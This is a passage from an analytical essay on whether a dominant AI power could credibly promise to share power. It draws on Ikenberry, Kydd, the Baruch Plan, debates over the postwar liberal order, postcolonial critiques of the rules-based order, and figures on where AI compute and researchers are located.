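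Ikenberry's main evidence is that the Western order survived the end of the Cold War. Many realists expected NATO to decay and Germany and Japan to act more independently, but a decade later neither had happened. He also thinks that Western institutions reassured Soviet leaders enough for them to accept a united Germany inside NATO. If he is right, this matters a great deal for the AI case, because the Soviet Union was a rival. But the Soviet Union still had its nuclear weapons, so it did not have to rely on Western restraint alone. A country facing superintelligence of the kind Aschenbrenner expects might have no similar protection.

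Reviewing the book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praised it as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that binding institutions really limit a hegemon's power. Ikenberry concedes that after 1945 the United States tried to bind other states to institutions while leaving itself as free as possible. The United States could also leave those institutions, since no court could force it to stay.

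Ikenberry argues that a wide gap in power makes institutional deals easier, because the strong state is in a position to offer restraint and weak states badly want it. His critics reply that institutions restrain the leader least when the gap is widest. I think both are right, because Ikenberry is mostly explaining why states sign such deals, while his critics are asking why the leader would keep them. Under the AI plans, the difference between signing a deal and keeping it is unusually large, because the power gap would keep growing after the deal was signed. The victors Ikenberry studies, by contrast, expected their advantage to fade, so they had a reputation to protect, like Gowa's long-lived hegemon.

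Ikenberry has since conceded that he overstated the case for continuity after 1989. His *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) revisits that case in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order.

### Acts that a selfish state would not copy

If institutions cannot guarantee the promise, the leader could still try to raise *p* through its actions. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when this is possible. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy state can prove itself if it is willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than an untrustworthy one would.

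Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dominant state gains 20 from being trusted, whether it is benign or selfish. Either kind would lose only 1 by signing a declaration of good intentions, so both would sign and a rival would learn nothing. If the state gave other countries a veto over military uses of the best AI models, a benign state might lose 5 through delay, while a selfish one might lose 40 because it could no longer exploit those countries. Only the benign state would grant the veto, so a rival that saw it granted could believe the rest of the promise.

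Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of steps in the late 1980s to pull Soviet power back from Europe, often without asking for anything in return. An expansionist leader would not have done this, and even suspicious Western observers eventually changed their minds. Laboratory experiments by Yoder and Haynes (2020) strongly supported Kydd's model, though no laboratory can reproduce the fear of losing a country's independence. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd also argues that strong states can promote cooperation only if they are relatively trustworthy, so power alone is not enough to lead, at least while other countries have a choice.

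Yoder is less optimistic, because honest states often find these signals too risky to send. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against all the others. Likewise, an American government that sincerely wanted to share AI might refuse to hand over its best models for fear that terrorists would steal them, and the refusal would look selfish to Beijing. Public promises don't help much either, because experiments have found that voters punish leaders less for breaking an assurance to an adversary than for backing down from a threat, and sometimes don't punish them at all. Moreover, Gorbachev gave up power that his country was struggling to afford, whereas the United States would have to give up power while its own was growing.

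### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should control atomic energy. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he quoted the commission's instructions to work by "separate stages", each building the confidence needed for the next. The United States and the Soviet Union both called for the eventual abolition of atomic weapons but disagreed about who should go first.

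Baruch built on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an earlier American study. In the text published by the Nuclear Museum, international control could start with raw materials, then extend to industrial production and finally explosives. The United States did not have to stop making bombs when the plan was proposed, or even when it took effect. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch would have reduced the American arsenal in stages tied to progress on international control. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to outsiders early on. It would also have lost its veto over punishments for violations, in an organisation where the United States had many more supporters.

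Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet proposal five days later, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Moscow wanted to abolish the weapons before setting up the authority, and it insisted on keeping its veto. It argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. But this order only reversed the commitment problem, because the Americans would have had to disarm first and then trust Stalin not to build a bomb in secret. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan was dead. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout.

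Historians disagree about what the refusal shows. Some think that two governments that mainly wanted security could not trust each other, and that the unequal terms made the mistrust worse, while others think that Stalin was determined to have the bomb and would have refused any terms. Kydd leans towards the second view, because he thinks most Cold War mistrust was justified by Soviet untrustworthiness. Soviet records offer him some support. The Digital Archive's collection of these records, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, describes Stalin and Molotov as following the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. It is still unclear whether they would have wanted a deal if they had thought the Americans would keep it.

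The Soviet refusal is weak evidence of Soviet intentions, because a government that wanted a fair agreement had good reason to reject this one, and so did a government that only wanted the bomb. If both were equally likely to refuse, the refusal shouldn't change our estimate of which kind of government it was. The American offer was weak evidence for the same reason. A generous United States might have made it, but so might one that hoped to keep its monopoly while looking reasonable, because the plan let it keep its bombs until late in the process. Stopping production during the talks would have given Moscow stronger evidence of good intentions, since a government bent on keeping its advantage would have been reluctant to do it.

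### Making an AI promise harder to break

The surest remedy is to share power before the lead is secure. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, and that under an old European diplomatic custom, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. With AI, this depends on whether the leader can take back what it shares. It can cut off access to a model running on American servers in minutes, but it cannot recall a copy that another country already holds, and it would struggle to recover chips from foreign data centres.

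Anything that makes the promise believable also shrinks the dominant state's lead, and a copied model could help terrorists as well as governments. The chip controls that Amodei and Aschenbrenner favour rule out the most convincing gift to the country whose trust matters most. The United States could still make such gifts to partners, which would at least show whether it was willing to give up some control.

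Reducing what the winner gains at the loser's expense could also make the race safer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the winner gains less at the loser's expense, a joint pause becomes rational even if the states are less afraid of losing control of AI. A promise to share power would have this effect only if the other state believed it.

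Joint control of computing power would go further. Several governments could hold keys to the largest data centres, so that none of them could train or run the most powerful models alone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tools that might help, such as chip inventories and chips that report their location, though they propose them mainly to keep chips from smugglers and terrorists. Baruch's dispute over the veto would return. The leader would block penalties against itself if every partner had a veto, and would probably not join if none did. Location would matter too, since a government can seize a data centre on its own soil even if the treaty gives other governments keys to it.

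Outside inspectors could check that the leader was keeping its word. Satellites can give a fair idea of how much computing power a data centre has, but according to the LessWrong essay, it is far harder to tell from a distance what software the centre is running. Inspectors inside the building could find out more, but exposing a violation helps only if somebody can still punish it.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that any bid for a monopoly would invite an attack, much as a nuclear first strike would invite retaliation. If they are right, rivals could believe the leader's promise because they could still punish the leader for breaking it. This arrangement would be dangerous because it would rely on nuclear powers threatening each other's data centres, and it would stop working if the leading AI became good enough to defend its own side's data centres.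 The LessWrong essay suggests building restraint into the AI, so that it would refuse to help its own government subdue other countries. Outsiders would need to check how the leader had trained that AI and that the leader had no other AI without the same restraint.

Partners who supply something essential already have some leverage and need no new treaty to use it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. If Washington broke its promises, these suppliers could slow the next generation of American AI, which gives their objections more weight than lobbying Congress would. But chips already delivered would keep working, and the leverage shrinks as the United States learns to do without its suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly urge the country to make advanced chips at home, because a war over Taiwan could cut off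 the supply. Most countries supply nothing so hard to replace, and would have to hope that the Dutch and the Taiwanese used their leverage to protect others as well as themselves.

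## Was the postwar liberal order as benign as its defenders say?

A government deciding how far to trust an American promise about AI would look at how the United States has used its power in the past. Defenders of American leadership usually point to the liberal international order, the institutions, alliances and trade rules that the United States and its partners built after 1945. Ikenberry (2018) writes in *The end of liberal international order?* that they organised it around economic openness, multilateral institutions, security cooperation and solidarity among democracies. If that is right, the world has already had a long trial of democratic leadership, and it went fairly well.

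In 2018, while many American experts were accusing Donald Trump of wrecking the postwar liberal order, several scholars replied that the order had never existed in the form those experts remembered. Few of these critics denied that American power had done some good, but they disagreed with the order's defenders, and often with each other, about what had produced the benefits and who had not received them.

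### A by-product of the Cold War

In *The Myth of the Liberal Order* (Allison, 2018), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison rejects the idea that the order kept the great powers at peace. He points out that two nuclear-armed blocs faced each other for more than four of the seven peaceful decades. Each superpower kept its own allies in line, and fear of nuclear war led both to accept some limits. They would not use nuclear weapons, openly kill each other's soldiers or send troops into the other's recognised sphere. The last limit meant leaving eastern Europe under Soviet domination. On this account, peace came from a balance of power, and Hungarians and Czechs were among those who suffered for it.

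Allison also argues that the United States, which had avoided peacetime alliances for most of its history, changed course because it feared the Soviet Union. It wanted western Europe and Japan on its side because of their economic and strategic weight. In his view, without the Soviet threat there would have been no NATO and no Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild western Europe. He acknowledges that the United States promoted freedom abroad when it could do so at little risk to itself.

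Mazarr (2018), a political scientist at RAND, replied in *The Real History of the Liberal Order* that planning for the order began before the Cold War. Roosevelt was discussing a United Nations with Churchill by 1941, and the Bretton Woods conference, which produced the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, met in 1944, when the Soviet Union was still an ally. Mazarr thinks American officials mainly wanted to prevent a repeat of the 1930s and turned to a narrower "free world" only when cooperation with Moscow failed.

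Mazarr is right about the economic institutions, which Allison wrongly lists as Cold War tools. But the Marshall Plan and NATO came later, and they provide much of the best evidence of American generosity. The earlier plans were also less liberal than they look now. A scholar interviewed on The International Security Podcast argues that Roosevelt treated the Atlantic Charter, the 1941 statement of Allied principles, as propaganda to cheer up the British, and that he meant to run the world with Stalin. The United Nations gave permanent seats and vetoes to the Soviet Union and to two colonial empires, Britain and France. Washington wanted an order before the Soviet Union became its enemy, but that order did not require its members to be free.

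In a second article, *The Truth About the Liberal Order*, Allison asks of each institution whether the great powers would have gone to war without it and whether it could have kept the peace alone. He thinks only American power, used to contain the Soviet Union, was sufficient. This test is too strict. Smoking causes a great deal of lung cancer even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease, and the United Nations could likewise have made war less likely without being necessary or sufficient for peace.

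Realists answer Kagan that the United States was generous after 1945 largely because it needed strong allies against a rival, and Allison's account of the Marshall Plan and NATO supports this view.

### Coups, threats and friendly dictators

Allison still credits American power with the peace, but the security scholar Patrick Porter examines more closely how the United States used that power. In *A World Imagined*, a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, he argues that a superpower trying to impose liberal rules will always meet governments and movements that refuse them. It then has to threaten or overthrow these opponents, or find local allies to deal with them, and those allies may be illiberal. In his view, breaking the rules was part of how the United States kept order rather than a lapse from it.

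Porter gives many examples. In 1953 the United States and Britain backed the overthrow of Mohammad Mossadegh, an Iranian prime minister committed to secular democracy. A year later the CIA helped remove Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. In Indonesia, Washington supported Suharto, a dictator who rose to power amid the massacre of hundreds of thousands of suspected communists. NATO had members under authoritarian rule, including Portugal and, for some years, Greece.

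The United States pressured democratic allies too. Before the Italian election of 1948, the CIA funded anti-communist parties and forged documents to discredit the communists. In 1973 and 1974 Nixon and Kissinger suspended intelligence and nuclear cooperation with Britain to punish it during a diplomatic quarrel. Washington also used threats of abandonment to make West Germany, Japan and Taiwan give up nuclear weapons programmes, though other countries were probably safer as a result.

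Whether the Suez crisis of 1956 counts against the order depends on whose perspective one takes. After Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, the American fleet harassed British ships, and President Eisenhower refused to support the collapsing pound until Britain agreed to a ceasefire. Porter rightly counts this as coercion of an ally, but an Egyptian could call it the best example of the order working, since the United States made its own friends stop a colonial war. Allison compares it with the Soviet response to Hungary's attempt to leave the Soviet bloc that same year. Both superpowers enforced discipline, but the Soviet Union sent tanks into Budapest, while the United States relied mainly on money and oil, which was a large difference for the people affected.

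Porter thinks American leaders sincerely believed in liberalism and often hurt people because they were too confident in it, so he does not accuse them of simple hypocrisy. He also says that "islands of liberty" grew under American protection and that, given the totalitarian alternatives in 1945, people should be grateful that the superpower was the United States. The publisher's description of his later book, *The False Promise of Liberal Order*, calls the American order the gentlest yet. Porter accepts Kagan's comparison with the alternatives but rejects the claim that American rule was benign.

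### What the defenders can point to

In *Liberal World*, the best-known defence of the order, Deudney and Ikenberry (2018) argue that the order has lasted because it serves its members' interests. Companies, farmers and officials in many countries have built their plans around its rules, so they fight to keep them. For example, American farmers and manufacturers who sold to Mexico and Canada lobbied Trump not to leave the North American trade agreement. NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse, which Ikenberry had stressed earlier in *After Victory*, fits the same argument.

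Their argument also covers countries that were never liberal. They write that most of the institutions require members only to keep their commitments. The Soviet Union worked with the United States through the World Health Organization to wipe out smallpox, and dictatorships joined democracies in the 1987 agreement that has protected the ozone layer. These efforts benefited nearly everyone, but they weaken the claim that the order was good because its leader was a democracy, since the Soviet Union helped supply the benefits.

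On trade, the defenders have a strong case that the system became far more open than it had been in the 1930s. Porter replies that the United States protected its own industries whenever doing so served its interests. Ronald Reagan praised free trade but doubled the share of imports facing restrictions. Under Bill Clinton, subsidised American rice undercut farmers in Haiti, and Clinton later apologised. George W. Bush, however, raised steel tariffs in 2002 but withdrew them 20 months later because the European Union threatened to retaliate. Trade rules could restrain even the United States when a large enough economy backed them, but Haiti was too small to make such a threat.

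Decolonisation also partly supports the defenders' case. Deudney and Ikenberry admit that imperialism and racism marred Western history but say that liberals were always at the forefront of the fight against them. The postwar order strengthened the norm against conquest, and the United States helped dismantle the British Empire's economic system. But colonised peoples won independence mostly through their own efforts, and some had to fight members of the order for it.

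Much of this argument is about whether the order was *liberal*, which is a separate question from whether it was *benign*. For decades, Japan kept one of the most restrictive trade systems of any free country while under American protection, an illiberal arrangement that was very good for Japan. In Russia in the 1990s, American officials and economists urged rapid privatisation and the end of price controls, liberal policies that Porter associates with a deep recession, criminal oligarchs and a rise in early deaths. Russian officials share the blame, but the example is a reason to doubt that liberal intentions are enough.

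### Which countries and which years?

Defenders and critics of the order agree on more facts than the titles of their papers suggest. Deudney and Ikenberry, who defend it, write that during the Cold War it was mainly an arrangement among democracies in Europe, North America and East Asia. Staniland, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks even this overstates how democratic the order was, because South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies for much of the period. In *Misreading the "Liberal Order"* (2018), he describes the order as real around the north Atlantic but much less substantial in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. He notes that Deudney and Ikenberry's article does not mention Vietnam, Iraq, Afghanistan or Libya.

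In *Bound to Fail* (2019), Mearsheimer distinguishes international orders, which include all the great powers, from bounded orders, which one great power leads for its own group. He argues that the American-led order of the Cold War was bounded, and that it was realist because its purpose was to compete with the Soviet bloc. A liberal international order became possible only after 1990, when a liberal democracy had no rival and was free to remake other countries. He thinks this order then undermined itself. Wars to spread democracy met nationalist resistance, open markets put many Western workers out of work, and trade helped China grow until unipolarity ended.

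Other realists are not sure that liberalism was to blame. The ISSF, a forum for security scholars, published a roundtable on a related book by Mearsheimer. In it, Wohlforth objected that Mearsheimer had not checked whether illiberal states overreach in the same way. Layne thought the United States had pursued liberal hegemony for over a century, so the end of the Cold War could not explain the policy.

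| | What counts as the order | Where and when it existed |
|---|---|---|
| Deudney and Ikenberry | Alliances, open trade and shared institutions | Mainly among democracies until 1991, then worldwide |
| Mazarr | The United Nations, economic bodies and their rules, but not American primacy | Widely, since the 1940s |
| Porter | Everything the United States did to order the world, including coups | Worldwide since 1945, with liberal islands |
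| Staniland | Rules, alliances and support for democracy | Solid in the north Atlantic, thin elsewhere |
| Mearsheimer | An order that includes all great powers and spreads liberalism | Only after the Cold War |

Whether the postwar order looks benign depends largely on how it is defined. Mazarr accuses critics of blaming the order for things that the United States did on its own account. The distinction is fair to institutions such as the World Health Organization, which were not responsible for the coup against Árbenz. But a definition that assigns every coup to American policy and every vaccination campaign to the order guarantees a favorable verdict. A country facing a dominant United States has to deal with all of it, including its intelligence services and its army. Porter's wide definition is therefore better for judging whether such dominance is benign, as long as it also includes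 the aid, the protection and the open markets.

Counted that way, West Germany and Japan did very well, recovering from the war under American protection and becoming rich democracies. Guatemala lost an elected government and later went through a long civil war. The Soviet threat helps to explain both outcomes. Washington wanted West Germany and Japan to be strong because strong allies would help to contain Moscow. It mostly wanted Guatemala to stay out of the communist camp, and a friendly dictator could ensure that. The rivalry that made the United States generous towards countries whose strength it needed also made it ruthless towards some whose loyalty it doubted, which complicates the realist view that a rival makes the leading state behave better.

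### A beneficiary's admission

In January 2026 the critics got unexpected support from Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former governor of the Bank of England. In a speech to the World Economic Forum, published as *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026) and given while Trump was threatening tariffs over Greenland, he said that countries like Canada had always known the story of the rules-based order was "partially false". He said that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them and enforced trade rules unevenly, and that international law applied more strictly to some countries than to others. Canada kept quiet, by his account, because the fiction was useful and American hegemony helped to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He argued that this bargain had stopped working now that great powers were using trade and finance as weapons.

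Carney borrowed an image from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer under communism puts a party slogan in his window without believing it. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because the greengrocer displayed his sign to avoid trouble, whereas Canada went along largely because it was prospering. Still, the admission is good evidence about why allies accepted American leadership. They had to believe only that the benefits were worth the exemptions and that the exemptions would mostly harm other people, not that the United States was benevolent.

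Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, reported a standing ovation for Carney. India's World's *Mark Carney's Theory of International Order* contrasted the praise in Western countries with jibes from elsewhere about how he treated American coercion. A column in Malaysia's Malay Mail (2026) accused Canada of a "myth of innocence" about its own part in the postwar order. The Global Public Policy Institute's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism and Honesty* (2026) was more welcoming, because many non-Western countries had complained for years about double standards. It described how a German participant in one of the institute's programmes praised the rules-based order and met "horror and disbelief" from the South Africans present.

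Others questioned the history. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, in *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies* (2026), took the speech to mean that the fiction had mainly hidden how much the free world, especially Europe, depended on the United States. Phenomenal World's *Rupture, What Rupture?* (2026) argued that such ruptures had happened before. Michael McFaul, the former US ambassador to Russia, wrote in *The International Order Is Not Dead Yet* that the old system was not very liberal and was international for only a few years. As his title shows, he has not given up on it, but his view of its history is now close to that of the critics of 2018.

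Ikenberry has also grown more pessimistic about the order's survival. In 2018 he and Deudney expected Trump to renegotiate the order's bargains rather than destroy them. In February 2026 he told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that collapse had become more likely and that the administration was trying to dismantle the system. He still thinks the institutions are hard to destroy, and that middle powers such as Canada and Japan could keep them going until a later American government wants to return. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, predicts a patchwork of regional orders with weakened global institutions at its centre.

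According to the 2018 defence, the order served American interests so well that any administration would have to sustain it. Events since then count heavily against that prediction, though less against the institutions themselves.

### What would it mean to extend this order to AI?

The postwar order's history includes both the Marshall Plan and the coup in Iran, so it offers precedents for promoting democracy and for propping up dictators. A promise that AI leadership will extend that order therefore does not tell anyone which to expect. Staniland makes a similar complaint about foreign policy in general.

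If Allison is right, other countries should expect the most generous terms while the contest with China is still open. Cheap access to American models would help keep them in the coalition, as the Marshall Plan helped keep western Europe. After a decisive win, the United States would no longer have that reason to be generous. Mearsheimer's account is gloomier, because the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hopes for would bring back the conditions in which, he thinks, the United States set out to remake other countries by force.

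Porter's reading suggests looking at how the leader would enforce its AI rules. It might inspect foreign data centres while keeping its own military systems closed, and an autocrat with plenty of cheap electricity might easily join a democratic coalition. How a country fared would depend heavily on what Washington wanted from it. The Netherlands, which supplies machines that American chips depend on, could hope to be treated somewhat like West Germany. A poor country that mattered only because it might host a Chinese data centre would have more reason to fear being treated like Guatemala.

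Even the history that the order's defenders cite gives limited support to a strategy of winning first and sharing later. Deudney and Ikenberry write that competition with autocracies pushed democracies to reform themselves and work together, and that the Soviet collapse removed a main source of their solidarity. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together against smallpox while neither had won the Cold War. If cooperation between rivals is the part of the postwar order worth extending, the United States could start building shared AI safety institutions with China now, without waiting for a commanding lead. Carney seems to want a different safeguard, which is cooperation among like-minded democracies. He told his Davos audience that Canada was working with them on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the companies that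 run the largest data centres.

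## Why do postcolonial scholars call the rules-based order selective?

People in Africa, Asia and Latin America had complained about uneven rules long before Carney did. Realists expect a dominant state to break rules that get in its way. Postcolonial scholars study how the effects of colonial rule outlast independence, and many of them think instead that the rules often favour strong states to begin with, because strong states wrote them. If so, a leading country could obey every rule and still treat others unfairly. This complicates the case for the United States winning the AI contest first and then negotiating common rules from a position of strength.

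### Sovereignty on conditions

In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the legal scholar Antony Anghie argues that European lawyers formed much of the idea of sovereignty, a state's right to govern itself, while deciding what they could do to the people they were colonising. Textbooks often say instead that Europeans worked out the idea among themselves and later extended it to everyone else.

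Anghie begins with Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian of the 1530s. Vitoria held that the native peoples of the Americas were rational and owned their land, a generous view for the time. But he held that a universal law gave Spaniards the right to travel and trade there, and that Spain could make war on anyone who resisted. By treating the native peoples as equals under this law, he gave Spain a legal reason to conquer them.

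Nineteenth-century lawyers reserved full membership of the legal community for "civilised" states. They recognised an African ruler's sovereignty when he signed away land by treaty, but did not think the law forbade invading his territory. After the First World War, the League of Nations let outside powers govern former German and Ottoman territories until it judged the inhabitants ready to govern themselves. Anghie thinks that throughout this history lawyers measured societies against a supposedly universal standard, found them backward and authorised others to improve them. He thinks the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank repeated the pattern when they made loans depend on "good governance".

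The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni argues in *International Institutions Today* (2004) that after former colonies gained seats at the United Nations, many economic decisions moved to bodies that rich countries controlled. In the IMF, votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone. Countries that joined the World Trade Organization also had to accept its rules on patents, including patents on medicines that some of them had previously let any company copy.

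Chimni concludes that these bodies are growing into a global state that serves powerful countries and an international class of capitalists. That goes too far, because weaker countries can also win concessions from these bodies. In 2001 developing countries fought for, and got, confirmation from the WTO's members that governments could override drug patents to protect public health.

Amitav Acharya, a political scientist who studies how order looks from outside the West, gives weaker countries a larger role in this history. In *The End of American World Order* (2014), he describes the American-led order as like a club, whose benefits reached much of Asia and Africa late or not at all. But he also shows that countries outside the club made rules of their own. Latin American governments campaigned against foreign intervention long before the United States accepted any such limit, and 29 Asian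 and African governments took up the principle of non-intervention at Bandung, Indonesia, in 1955. This complicates Anghie's history, because if weak states wrote some of the rules to protect themselves from strong ones, the rules are not just a continuation of colonialism.

### International law or the "rules-based order"?

American leaders often accuse other countries of breaking the "rules-based order". John Dugard, a South African jurist, asked in a 2023 editorial in the Leiden Journal of International Law why they don't say "international law" instead. International law comes mainly from treaties and established custom, and it rests on the consent of states. A state with a grievance can sometimes take it to the International Court of Justice. Nobody has published a list of the rules in the rules-based order, and it is unclear who makes them or whether they apply to a country that hasn't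 agreed to them.

Dugard thinks "rules-based order", a vaguer phrase than "international law", suits Washington. The United States accuses China of breaking the rules in the South China Sea but has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. It relies on disputed readings of the law on the use of force. It also protects some friendly countries, above all Israel, from penalties that it wants for others. Dugard later joined the legal team for South Africa's genocide case against Israel, so he is not neutral on Israel, but anyone can check which treaties the United States has joined.

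He is less convincing about motive. European governments use the two phrases interchangeably, as he admits, and the vaguer one covers some things that are useful without being law, such as technical standards and non-binding UN declarations. The distinction matters for AI because so little treaty law covers the technology. At first, the rules for the most powerful systems would probably consist of export licences, company policies and understandings among a few governments. A country accused of breaking them might have no court to go to.

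### Three cases

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. It can prosecute crimes committed on the territory of a state that has accepted its authority, even if the suspect's own country has not. Russia, Israel and the United States are not members. In March 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. President Biden called it justified, and his administration later gave the court evidence. In November 2024 the court issued warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and his former defence minister over the war in Gaza. Biden called those warrants outrageous, and in 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

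The court claimed authority over Putin and Netanyahu on similar grounds. American officials can point to differences, since many countries dispute that Palestine is a state and Israel has independent courts that could try its own leaders. These are serious legal arguments, but freezing a judge's bank account suggests that the US government did not trust them to succeed. The Pentagon was more consistent. In 2023 it resisted giving the court evidence against Russians because it feared setting a precedent for prosecuting Americans. Of the three cases, the US response to the court most strongly supports the charge of selectivity.

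The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is unequal by its own terms. Five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs for the time being, and every other member had to do without. In return, the others got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War stockpiles, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons. India, which has called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid", refused to sign and built a bomb. In 2008 the United States still persuaded the main supplier countries to let India buy civilian nuclear technology.

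Yet about 190 countries have joined the treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Ireland, which had neither an empire nor nuclear weapons, began the campaign that led to it. Most governments evidently preferred an unequal rule to having more neighbours with nuclear weapons, so the treaty is better evidence of inequality than of domination.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also the closest precedent for the lead-then-share strategy. Aschenbrenner compares his proposed AI rules to it, and Amodei's comparison with Atoms for Peace points to the same exchange of peaceful benefits for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons had to keep their side of the bargain from the day they joined, while countries with them could put theirs off. In 2017, after decades of waiting, 122 governments voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined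 it.

Ukraine and Gaza are harder to compare. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves and armed Ukraine. In October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel's campaign in Gaza then killed tens of thousands. The United States kept arming Israel, and by September 2025 it had vetoed six Security Council resolutions calling for a ceasefire.

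The laws on the treatment of civilians apply to both sides however a war begins. Ukraine had not attacked Russia, whereas Israel was responding to a massacre, which is a good reason to judge Russia's and Israel's decisions to fight differently, but not their treatment of civilians. In October 2022 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called Russian attacks that cut off Ukrainians' water and electricity acts of terror. When Israel announced a year later that it was cutting off Gaza's electricity, food and fuel, she did not use similar language.

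Western governments did not all agree. Ireland, Norway and Spain recognised a Palestinian state in 2024. Governments elsewhere were selective too. South Africa took Israel to the International Court of Justice but had abstained in March 2022 when the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion. Mongolia, a member of the International Criminal Court, hosted Putin in 2024 without arresting him. Double standards seem to be normal, but South Africa's have little effect on who wins a war, while the United States can veto Security Council resolutions, supply weapons and impose sanctions.

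### From colonies to data

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, brought this tradition into AI research. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. The paper argues that colonial patterns of power can survive without colonies, and it points to specific practices. Companies hire poorly paid workers in poor countries to label training data. They test systems where legal protection is weak, as the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica did in Nigeria's 2015 election. And a few rich countries write the ethical guidelines that others have to live with. The paper mostly asks researchers to notice these patterns and learn from the people affected, and does not show how common the patterns are.

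In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that a new kind of colonialism has begun, in which companies take human experience in the form of data as empires once took land. They compare the terms of service that users accept unread with the Requerimiento, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it. They don't claim that the violence is similar. But copying people's data, unlike taking their land, doesn't leave them without it, so the harm has to come from how the company uses the data. On their account, Americans are also being colonised and Chinese companies are among the colonisers, so the theory is more about companies and their users than about the United States and other countries.

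Later reporting strengthened the evidence for some of these claims. In January 2023 TIME reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text. Png argued in a 2022 paper that inviting people from poor countries to AI policy meetings does little if others have already set the agenda. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications and found that talk of a two-sided contest misrepresents who has AI capabilities and leaves out other countries' plans.

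People far outside postcolonial scholarship have since adopted the language of empire. In October 2026 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote in Foreign Affairs with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen that the United States and China were building AI empires. They argued that other countries come to depend on the two even without coercion. The Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), has a preface warning readers that calling China an empire reflects Western ideological bias.

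### Where the computers and the researchers are

In November 2026 the computer scientist Aditya Vashistha complained in TIME that most of humanity has little influence over AI. His essay, *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), draws on figures for computing power, electricity and researchers, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

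The research organisation Epoch AI used customs records to trace where AI chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The report adds that China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

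The electricity figures are from the International Energy Agency and cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced the employers of the researchers, a sample of more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

| Share of world total | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
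| Data centre electricity, 2024 | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by place of work | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |

All three AI measures are rough. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips could make up about a third of China's computing power, and customs records may miss them. For electricity, E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* reports an estimate of 74 terawatt-hours a year for China, compared with the IEA's figure of about 100. A single conference is also an imperfect guide to a profession. These limitations don't change the last column much.

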